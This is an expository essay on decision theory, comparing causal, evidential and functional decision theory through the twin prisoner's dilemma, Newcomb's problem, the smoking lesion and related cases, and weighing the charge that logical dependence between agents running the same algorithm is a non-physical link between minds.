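# Influence without causation: whether agents running the same algorithm can depend on each other's choices

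## The cases and the decision theories that disagree about them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when she is uncertain of their outcomes. Most decision theorists agree that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about whether to use the probability that the act would cause the outcome or the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act. In most everyday choices the two probabilities are equal. They can differ when someone else reaches a decision by the same reasoning as the agent, or has predicted what she will decide.

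Such cases have led to a family of theories on which an agent should reason as if her choice determined what every other agent running the same algorithm (the same step-by-step procedure) does, even though no signal passes between them. Critics call this incoherent or say it brings back a non-physical link between minds. Much of the dispute is about a few invented cases. The clearest involves two copies of one agent.

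### Two copies in sealed rooms

Imagine an agent that is a deterministic program: its code and its input together fix its output. An engineer copies it, runs the two copies in separate rooms on identical inputs, and allows no message between the rooms. Each copy wants money only for itself, and each must either cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the payoffs, for an agent and a "psychological twin" who reasons exactly as she does:

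| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | nothing for the agent, $1,001,000 for the twin |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 for the agent, nothing for the twin | $1,000 each |

This is a standard prisoner's dilemma, except that the players are twins. Each player gains by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would causally bring about. The agent's button does nothing in the other room, so an agent who follows CDT uses one and the same probability that her twin cooperates, say q, for both of her options:

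- Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000.
- Defecting is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which comes to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The table also shows this directly, since the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting in either column. Decision theorists say that defecting "dominates". The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by how good the agent should expect the world to be, given that she does it. Here the probability that the twin cooperates moves with the act, because the agent's own choice is evidence of the twin's. Let p be the probability that the twin matches her:

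- Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000.
- Defecting is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000.

Cooperating wins when p exceeds 0.5005. For perfect copies p is 1, and the comparison is between a million and a thousand.

EDT needs only a correlation for this, meaning that one event is more or less probable given another, and a correlation can exist without any influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, although the first toss does not affect the second. The correlation can also be weak. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) averaged the probability that the partners match given that the agent defects and the probability that they match given that she cooperates. EDT and CDT disagree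 once this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. With prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is again 0.5005, which two strangers who happen to think somewhat alike could exceed.

Lewis would defect even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he does. He reasons that the other will defect or not regardless of what he does, so defecting leaves him $1,000 better off. A defender of EDT can object that perfect copies never reach the two cells of the table where the prisoners choose differently, so CDT's extra $1,000 comes from comparing pairs of outcomes in which only one can occur. Both are right about the table, but they disagree over whether an agent should compare what she would get if only her own act varied, or what she can expect to get given each act.

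### A predictor and a lesion

The same clash came into philosophy through a different case, Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) introduced in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted her choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

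An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. The money is there or it is not, her hand cannot change that, and with any fixed probability that the box is full, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An agent who follows EDT takes one. Given that she one-boxes, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000; given that she two-boxes, 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum in their passage on EDT. It is a slip, and they give $990,000 further on.)

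Lewis (1979) argues that this is the same problem the twins face. He points out that the prediction only has to be something the agent cannot affect and that tends to match her choice. It doesn't have to come before the choice, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. A very good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same position and watch, and the other prisoner is such a replica. So the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner's choice serves as the prediction of the other's.

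The statistician Radford Neal thinks that vagueness about the predictor has kept the argument going. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus and spells out conditions that most authors leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, and the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since any earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. Neal takes both boxes if the predictor is merely good. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and then the agent could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the box to be filled, and on Neal's analysis CDT then favours one box too. This reasoning does not apply to the twins, because whichever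 room an agent is in, her button does nothing in the other one. In the prisoner's dilemma, on the usual assumptions, Neal defects.

One-boxers usually leave richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that this is an unusual problem that rewards irrationality. The reply fits the twin case less well, because nobody there rewards people for being a certain kind of agent. A causal decision theorist would have to say that the cooperator was lucky to have a twin who cooperated, but needlessly gave up $1,000 by cooperating herself.

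The smoking lesion is the case that counts against EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, so the two correlate even though neither affects the other.

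For simplicity, suppose that everybody with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent expects $990,000 given that she refrains and $11,000 given that she smokes. An agent who follows EDT therefore refrains, even though refraining doesn't protect her from anything. An agent who follows CDT smokes, and gains $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion.

A causal graph shows why. It has a variable for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, but none joins smoking and cancer. An intervention sets one variable from outside and cuts the arrows that lead into it. Suppose one person in ten has the lesion, and an experimenter picks people at random and makes them smoke. Their cancer rate is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%, the same as in the whole population.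 Among people who smoke of their own accord, the rate is 99%. In the graphical version of CDT, the agent treats her own act as an intervention, whereas in EDT she treats it as one more observation. The choice between the two theories also matters outside philosophy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical framework for learning agents that share a world, builds on EDT, partly because EDT allows routes to cooperation that CDT rules out.

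It is unclear how much the smoking lesion counts against EDT. In what is known as the tickle defence, defenders of EDT argue that once an agent notices her craving for a cigarette, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also reject EDT, call the case "badly confused". They argue that nobody would smoke in a population of agents who follow EDT, so the correlation that deters them from smoking would not exist, and that the case works only if the agent is ignorant of her own desires. They use other examples to argue against EDT.

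Still, the smoking lesion is useful for thinking about Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists have argued that one-boxing is foolish because it has the same structure as refraining from smoking, which is plainly foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining an agent who follows CDT and is offered two binding contracts. One, offered before the predictor makes her prediction, commits the agent to one-boxing. The other, offered before the cancer takes hold, commits her to not smoking. She would sign the first, because it raises her chance of getting a million, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. The two cases therefore differ in some way that matters to a chooser, even though the arithmetic is the same. The thought experiment does not show that one-boxing is right once the prediction has been made, because signing the contract early would cause the box to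 be full.

### Two kinds of "if"

The expected-utility calculations rest on different readings of the word "if". Lewis observes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers rely on indicative sentences, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Causal decision theorists use counterfactuals, which Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, define for this purpose as propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen".

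Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between what an act is evidence of and what it causes with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you should suspect that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. A chooser presumably cares about what her act causes, which is the best intuitive support for CDT.

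In the twin case, it is unclear what "if the agent defected" means. Suppose that the twins' program yields "cooperate" on the input they both receive. That is a mathematical fact, like the fact that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. We can then imagine the agent defecting in two ways. In the first, a fault in one room, such as a cosmic ray, makes her press the wrong button, and her twin still cooperates. In the second, the program itself yields "defect" on that input, so her twin defects too. But the program could not have yielded "defect" on that input, any more than the sum could have been different. A conditional whose "if" part could not be true, such as "if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, the calculator would show another number", is a counterpossible, and philosophers have no agreed account of when counterpossibles are true.

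Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates an act by what would be true if the agent's decision function output that act everywhere it is computed. An agent who follows FDT cooperates with her twin, takes one box, and smokes.

### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about the twins are often asking different questions. They may be asking whether the dependence between the two choices is causal, whether it is coherent (whether it makes sense to say that the twin would have chosen otherwise if the agent had), or whether it should guide choice. Answering one question does not settle the others, and the literature contains some surprising combinations of answers.

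Lewis grants that the two prisoners may be certain to decide alike. But he argues that this similarity is irrelevant to what they should do, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

The philosopher John Leslie also starts from the lack of causation but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he meets his mirror-image double. When he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie insists that he does not cause the second throw, because his double's hand moves the second stone. Similarly, if he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he is frightened by the snake that must be creeping up on himself. But he thinks he has more than evidence about the double, because if he were to throw, the double would throw. He calls this relation "quasi-causing"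 and holds that it is as good as causing for getting a second bird killed. Leslie therefore holds that the dependence is coherent, is not causal, and should guide choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him on all three points.

In Leslie's argument against defecting, suppose an actor replaces the double, watching you and copying your moves with an occasional slip. The payoff table is unchanged, and defecting still looks better in each column, but nobody would defect, because your move now causes the actor's. Comparing options column by column is therefore safe only when the other player's move does not depend on yours. Leslie is surely right about that, and Lewis need not deny it. They disagree about whether dependence without causation undermines the reasoning in the same way, and the actor example cannot show that it does.

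In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that the problem of counterpossibles is solvable, and that it does not arise for most human agents because they do not know which algorithm they run. He therefore defends FDT against the charge that it has no workable account of the conditionals it relies on. But he is a causal decision theorist, and he disagrees with the verdicts that FDT's supporters want from it.

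Not everyone accepts that the agent's decision in Newcomb's problem has no causal influence on what is in the box. Neal cites a view of Wolfgang Spohn's on which the agent has in effect decided before the predictor predicts, because her later deliberation only reveals a view she held all along. If so, her decision could affect the box's contents through ordinary causation. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different one.

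Of the decision theories, EDT depends least on whether an agent can coherently be said to settle another agent's choice without causing it. An agent who follows EDT considers what her twin is likely to do given that she cooperates, not what the twin would have done if the program had produced a different output. She would therefore still cooperate even if a critic proved that the idea of settling a choice without causing it was incoherent.

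## The defenders' view: acts depend on a shared function

An agent who follows EDT cooperates with her twin because her own act is good evidence about the twin's. Defenders of logical dependence also favor cooperating, but they think she has a better reason. They say the twin would defect if she did, because both run the same decision function and that function has only one output. This idea began with a magazine column, before the theories built on it were developed.

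### From long division to a decision theory

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a 1983 column about a game Hofstadter ran with twenty friends. Each friend sent him a single move, "cooperate" or "defect", which counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would make $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads to an answer to this problem, it leads every rational player to the same answer. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and since they earn more if all cooperate, a rational player cooperates. He called players who reason this way, and who rely on each other to do so, "superrational".

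His friends mostly disagreed. Fourteen defected and made $43 each, and the six who cooperated made $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the problem but decided that his move would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other moves as fixed.

Hofstadter replied by comparing the choice to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without needing to communicate. His solution, he wrote, depends "in no way on telepathy or bizarre forms of causality". He also imagined the other players' answers to the division lying in sealed envelopes on your desk. If you write 49, check your working and change it to 39, you correct your belief about what the envelopes contain without changing their contents. He thought the same was true of a player who switches from defecting to cooperating after reflection.

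The comparison explains how people can agree without a signal, but not how the result of reasoning can be fixed, like a quotient, and also be something the reasoner picks for its consequences. The schoolgirl gets 39 by dividing, not because she would like the boy to get 39. If somebody offered both children a prize for writing 49, the right answer would still be 39. A superrational player, on the other hand, is supposed to cooperate because she prefers a world in which everyone cooperates. A causal decision theorist can agree that reason gives every player the same answer and add that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter partly recognized the difficulty, since he called "choice" a misleading word for what his letter asked of people.

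In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) argues that genuine choices can exist in a completely mechanical universe. He treats choosing as a kind of computation in which an agent works out what would happen if she took each act, then takes the act with the best result. On this view, she still chooses even though the outcome of her computation is already determined, just as a machine still adds a list of numbers even though their sum is already determined.

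In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) defines a property P that a past state of the universe has if the laws of physics lead from it, a billion years later, to his right hand being in the air. In a deterministic universe, if he raises his hand now, the universe had P a billion years ago, and if he keeps it down, it did not. He claims exactly as much choice about P as he has about his hand, though he neither changes nor causes the past. In *Good and Real* he calls this a "subjunctive means-end relation", which is close to what Leslie had called quasi-causing. Drescher used it to defend cooperation between two competent players, each of whom can predict the other's move by solving the problem herself. But the talk presented no theory of when statements of the form "if I did this, that would be so" are true. Drescher said that his book sketches one, which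 he called a modified evidentialist theory, and that Yudkowsky and others might be converging on a more rigorous one.

Wei Dai proposed an "updateless" decision theory on the forum Less Wrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky followed with a "timeless" one in 2010. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) present FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. The idea reached a leading philosophy journal in a later version of the paper, where Levinstein and Soares (2020) write that an agent should regard all implementations of one function as giving the same result "for logical rather than causal reasons".

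### Calculators, aliens and a scribe

FDT rests on subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. Their standard example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if they work properly, both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and a person who has seen one display can infer the other. She can't be quite certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. Such errors weaken the link without removing it, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares allow for predictors who are right only 99% of the time.

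Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, so the example uses a pair found on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays still agree, although no earlier event taught both species to add. Two species could likewise arrive independently at the same decision theory. Universals, laws of nature or mathematical structures might explain the convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is, but they see no need to call the relationship causal.

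The alien example rules out the easiest causal explanation, but it does not show that the two calculators depend on anything they share. A critic can still say that each machine's circuits fully explain its own display.

Two things can match without one subjunctively depending on the other. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But a scribe who writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows would write a different number if it showed a different number. What she writes depends on the calculator causally, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it also depends on the calculator subjunctively. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

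This conclusion stretches their definition. The scribe copies numbers rather than adding them, so she and the calculator are not computing the same function in any ordinary sense. She is an example of subjunctive dependence only if the term is used more broadly, to mean that one thing would have been different had another been different. Causal dependence is plausibly a special case of this broader sense, since many causal decision theorists also use counterfactuals to state what an act would bring about. But the broader sense does not mention functions, so someone can accept this kind of dependence for the scribe without accepting dependence through a shared function for the aliens. FDT needs both kinds, because the shared function has to make a difference to each instance, which then has to affect its surroundings in the ordinary causal way.

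### Intervening on the function

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "banana" contains one letter "a" if you count types and three if you count tokens. A decision function is a type, and each run of it, on any system, is a token. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is a", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for this is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

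In symbols, let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x her observations, and V the value of the outcome. E stands for expected value and "do" for an intervention. Each theory tells her to choose the act a that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

- **CDT:** E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- **FDT:** E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT(P, G, x) is a function node, a variable in the graph that stands for the output of a mathematical function, in this case the agent's own decision function applied to her present inputs. The rule therefore mentions itself, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent only has to represent this output, not know it in advance. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

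CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. An agent who follows CDT updates her probabilities on what she has seen and then intervenes on her act. Under FDT the observation is part of the function's input, so an agent who sees something else intervenes on a different node. Dai's "updateless" theory takes its name from this feature. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Because FDT treats observations this way, an agent who follows it leaves the $1,000 even while she is looking at the million. Drescher recommends the same thing in his talk, though he calls it too "shockingly counter-intuitive" to defend in a short time.

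The differences between EDT, CDT and FDT don't matter in everyday decisions. All three recommend the same choice if an act causes everything that correlates with it.

### The twin case, node by node

In a causal graph of the twin case, one variable represents the twins' shared disposition. Arrows run from it to the agent's act and the twin's act, and from both acts to the payoff. An agent who follows CDT evaluates cooperating by setting her act to "cooperate", cutting the arrow into it, and recalculating everything downstream. The twin's act is not downstream of hers, so its probability stays the same, and she calculates that defecting pays $1,000 more.

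An agent who follows FDT draws almost the same graph, with a function node in place of the disposition. She evaluates cooperation as follows:

1. She sets the function node to "cooperate".
2. She follows the arrow to her own room, where her act becomes "cooperate".
3. She follows the other arrow to her twin's room, where the twin's act also becomes "cooperate".
4. She reads off her payoff, which is $1,000,000.

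Then she starts again with the node set to "defect". Both acts become "defect" and she gets $1,000. Cooperating is better by $999,000, so her function outputs "cooperate".

This fills the gap in Hofstadter's argument. A decision function produces its output by comparing the consequences of its possible outputs, whereas the schoolgirl divides without comparing the consequences of different quotients. The function's output can therefore be as fixed as her answer of 39 and still depend on its consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent reason that "this course of reasoning hereby concludes *cooperate*".

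The calculation also works for imperfect copies. If the twin departs from the function's output one time in a hundred, cooperating is worth $990,000 and defecting $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives. FDT counts the correlation because the graph has an arrow from the function to each room, and in the twin case this reason is its only difference from EDT. The rule does not provide those arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and say that working out how to draw one from observation and experiment may be the theory's largest open problem.

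Causal decision theorists will object that defecting still dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that comparing the options column by column changes the agent's act while holding her decision function's output fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If one instead holds fixed that the twins match, defecting no longer dominates. They admit that this doesn't refute causal decision theory, because each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so neither side can settle the argument by appealing to dominance.

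Soares and Levinstein try to break the tie with a case in which the causal kind of dominance seems to give bad advice. Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already decided where to look, and he predicts her movements perfectly. She can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for nothing, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping death is worth $1,000 to her, and dying on Olympus would give her a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Her net payoffs are:

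| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in Damascus** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Agent in Aleppo** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Agent on Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so an agent who follows any standard version of CDT won't climb. She goes to one of the cities, where Death meets her, and gets nothing. An agent who follows FDT reasons that Death chose his destination by running her decision function, so he will be wherever she goes. Going to either city is therefore worth nothing and climbing is worth $500, so she climbs.

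A causal decision theorist can insist that the climber, having found Death on the mountain, would have lived if she had stayed in town. But the climber knows before she sets out that she can never take advantage of this. The case is a serious problem for CDT, but it doesn't establish logical dependence. An agent who follows EDT also climbs, simply because her climbing is evidence that Death will be on Olympus. Defenders of FDT need other cases to show that some correlations should not count in a decision.

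### Why a predictor is not like a lesion

The smoking lesion is meant to be such a case. Its arithmetic matches that of Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correlation arises differently. To predict reliably, Newcomb's predictor has to build some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the representation is accurate, it yields the same act as the agent's own decision function. The agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind, so the function node gets an arrow to the prediction as well as to her act.

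The probability that the opaque box is full becomes 99% when the agent sets the node to "one-box" and 1% when she sets it to "two-box". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she thinks it foolish to imagine her act changing without also imagining a change in the function that produces it, and she knows that the predictor is good at reasoning about that function. They stress that she doesn't believe in backward causation and would deny that any signal passes between her and the predictor.

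In the smoking lesion problem, whether the agent gets cancer does not depend on a model of her. The lesion affects her tastes, which Yudkowsky and Soares represent with two nodes, one for a decision function that likes smoking and one for a decision function that does not. Whether she has the lesion determines which function her body runs, and she cannot tell which it is. Suppose one person in ten has the lesion and the agent is running the function that likes smoking. She compares setting that function's node to "smoke" with setting it to "refrain". Her probability of having the lesion is one in ten in both cases, so her chance of avoiding cancer is worth 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $990,000 = $892,000 either way. She smokes because smoking adds 0.1 × $1,000, or $100, given the one-in-ten chance she assigns to this function controlling her action.

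The smoking lesion problem depends on an agent who does not know her own desires, so Soares and Levinstein prefer a case without this flaw. A rumour says that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

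An agent who follows EDT pays because, given the letter, the house must be clean if she pays and she loses $1,000, whereas it must have termites if she refuses and she loses $1,000,000. She can know her own desires perfectly and still reason like this, so the tickle defence does not help her. An agent who follows FDT draws arrows from the function node to her act and to the predictor's decision about the letter, but none to the termites. Changing her function's output to "pay" would change when she receives the letter but not whether the house has termites. Paying costs her $1,000 whether or not there are termites, so she refuses.

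An agent who follows CDT also refuses to pay. If she has termites, she thinks that had she paid, the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000. An agent who follows FDT thinks instead that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, and only this answer is consistent with a predictor who makes no mistakes.

It is not always easy to tell whether something is like a predictor or like a lesion. In Andy Egan's case, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath consists in what one would do in various circumstances. The trait then depends on the agent's decision function, and she refrains because pressing would make her a psychopath. But they acknowledge that psychopathy could also be a condition that partly controls her acts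 and does not depend on her function, much like a lesion. The graph would then have no arrow from the function to the trait, and the argument "if I pressed it, I'd be a psychopath" would fail. The decision rule is the same on both readings, but applying it requires first deciding what psychopathy is.

The same difficulty arises in a case discussed by James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot and also makes them miss. Hitting him is worth 10 to the agent, missing is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0. Soares and Levinstein do not draw an arrow from the lesion to the agent's function node, even though people with the lesion shoot more often, because a function's output on given inputs is a mathematical fact that no lesion can alter. They propose that the lesion affects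 how likely a person is to shoot or hold fire automatically, whatever FDT recommends. In the cases where FDT does control the act, the chance of a lesion is still one in five, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it.

Soares and Levinstein concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists say much the same about why two-boxers end up poorer, since a two-boxer can't change what is in the box by the time she chooses. Soares and Levinstein can reject that defense while relying on a similar one only if the prediction depends on the agent's function and the lesion does not.

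## The critics' view: this is a non-physical link between minds

In the graphs that FDT uses, the main difference between Newcomb's predictor and the smoker's lesion is an arrow from a decision function to a prediction. Many critics doubt that this arrow corresponds to anything in the world. A function has no mass or location, so if it determines what two bodies do in separate sealed rooms, it looks rather like a soul that the two bodies share.

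Dualism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the view that the mental and the physical are both real and that neither can be assimilated to the other. Its best-known difficulty is explaining how a non-physical mind could move a body whose movements physics already accounts for. Critics who accuse logical decision theories of dualism say that these theories posit a link between minds that no physical process carries, and so face the same difficulty.

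Critics often make this complaint without using the word "non-physical". Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "nothing you can do has any effect" on what is in the box in front of a one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a version of the complaint against their own theory. An agent who follows FDT acts as though she could control abstract mathematical functions and events in her own past, so perhaps the cases in which she does well merely reward her delusions. They reply that CDT agents are no less deluded, since they also imagine an agent acting otherwise when her action is already determined. Even if this is correct, it would not show that the link exists.

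FDT does not add a force or a message to physics, so the critics' charge is false if that is what they mean. A dualist who thinks that souls move bodies should expect some neuron to fire when physics alone would not have made it fire, but a defender of FDT expects no such thing. Two physicists with a complete description of the twins' rooms would predict the same current in every wire and the same button presses, even if one favoured CDT and the other FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that, in the termite letter case, agents who follow CDT and FDT have similar beliefs about the actual world but disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

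The link also doesn't have to join whole minds. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm. If someone lets the wind on her face and her latest train of thought affect what she draws, no copy of that whole process existed in the past. But she may use a much simpler procedure to decide whether to one-box, and a predictor could well have run that procedure. Soares imagines a predictor who can't work out what she will draw but easily works out how many boxes she will take.

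These points don't answer a more careful version of the charge. Even without positing a new force, FDT tells an agent to treat a function, which is non-physical, as making a difference to physical events. Critics can object that physics already explains those events without the function, that the dependence runs in the opposite direction, or that an agent's choice can't make a difference to what she already sees.

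### Nothing left for the function to do

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that applies here, though he aimed it at a view about the mind. On that view, mental properties depend on the brain and cause behaviour, but they are not identical to any physical property. Take a thirsty man who reaches for a glass. Kim's "exclusion argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Some pattern of firing neurons is enough to move the man's arm.
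2. His thirst is a different property from that pattern of firing.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, such as two bullets that reach a victim's heart at the same moment.
4. So his thirst does not cause him to reach for the glass. The neurons have already done all the work.

One reply is to deny the second step and say that thirst is itself something physical. This reply is harder to defend for a function that different machines can share. The human and alien calculators may have no component in common, so the function they both compute can't be identical to the circuits of either.

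Applied to the twins, the argument is that the circuits and the input in each room are enough to make that twin press "cooperate", which leaves nothing for the shared function to cause. The function is an even less plausible cause than thirst, because thirst at least occurs at a particular time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes FDT as treating the decision function "as the sole cause of the action". Kim's premises rule this out if it is taken literally.

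Defenders don't have to take the link literally. Levinstein and Soares hold that instances of the same algorithm agree for logical reasons, and an argument about rival causes doesn't apply to a logical connection that nobody claims is a cause. But defenders then have to explain how something that causes nothing can help explain what happens.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe a kind of explanation they call program explanation. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. The temperature of the water did not strike anything, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass that hard. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, by analogy with a computer program, which moves no electrons itself but ensures that something in the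 hardware will. Explaining the crack by the temperature also tells us something that an account of the single molecule leaves out, which is that if that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the flask.

A shared function can explain the twins' behaviour in the same way, without adding anything to the physics of either room. Each twin runs a function that yields "cooperate" on her input, and this ensures that some physical process in her room will end with her pressing the "cooperate" button, whatever her hardware is made of.

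Engineers often reason this way. Suppose one computer drives two robot arms wired in parallel. An engineer who asks what happens if the program outputs "raise" concludes that both arms go up. If she then gives each arm its own computer, with the same software and the same inputs, her reasoning about the program stays the same and the arms move as before. She doesn't need to believe in a non-physical link between the arms to reason this way.

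A causal decision theorist will object that the example involves only ordinary causation. With a single computer, one electrical event is a common cause of both movements. With two computers, the engineer changes both movements by loading new software onto each machine. But the agent in the twin case is like one of the computers, not the engineer, and nothing she does loads software onto her twin.

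So program explanation answers Kim's argument without giving defenders all they need. If sealed flasks in two cities crack while holding water at the same temperature, the temperature explains both cracks in Jackson and Pettit's sense, but cooling one flask would not have saved the other. A defender will say that this is the wrong comparison, because an agent who supposes that her function yields "defect" is doing something more like supposing that hot water in general exerted less pressure, in which case both flasks would survive. A critic can answer that a flask has no control over how much pressure hot water exerts. At this point the two sides are no longer disagreeing about exclusion, but about whether the agent can sensibly suppose a different output and whether the output is up to her.

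### Which comes first, the function or the behaviour

Suppose a calculator were wired to show 7337 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. The sum would still be 7336, and the calculator would no longer be an adding machine. This suggests that defenders have the relationship backwards when they say that the function determines what the machine does. What the machine does, and would do with other inputs, determines which function describes it, just as the path of a thrown ball determines which parabola describes it.

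If that is right, FDT gives the wrong answer about the twins. If the agent had defected, she would have been running a different function, not the same function with a different output. Her twin would still be running the original function and would still cooperate, as causal decision theorists already think.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a decision rule of this kind, on which an agent asks what would happen if she used some other decision function. The rule seems to avoid impossible suppositions, since an agent could have used another function. They reject it because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has predicted the output of the function that the agent actually uses. That prediction stays the same when she merely imagines using another function. To make it change, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one,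 which brings back the impossible supposition. This explains why FDT needs to suppose that a function has a different output, but it won't persuade a critic who thinks that the prediction should stay the same.

A better answer separates the fact that the calculator adds from the fact that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Critics are right that the first depends on the machine's wiring, but arithmetic settles the second. Once we know that the machine adds, we can use pencil and paper to work out what it will display, without opening the case. Defenders need only this step, in which the result of the sum explains the display.

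The critic may call this circular, because showing 7336 for this sum is part of what makes the machine an adding machine. The defender can reply that the machine adds because of how its parts carry digits from one column to the next, and that this arrangement determines its answer even to sums nobody has tried. That reply is reasonable if there is a physical fact about which algorithm a machine runs, but some critics deny that there is such a fact.

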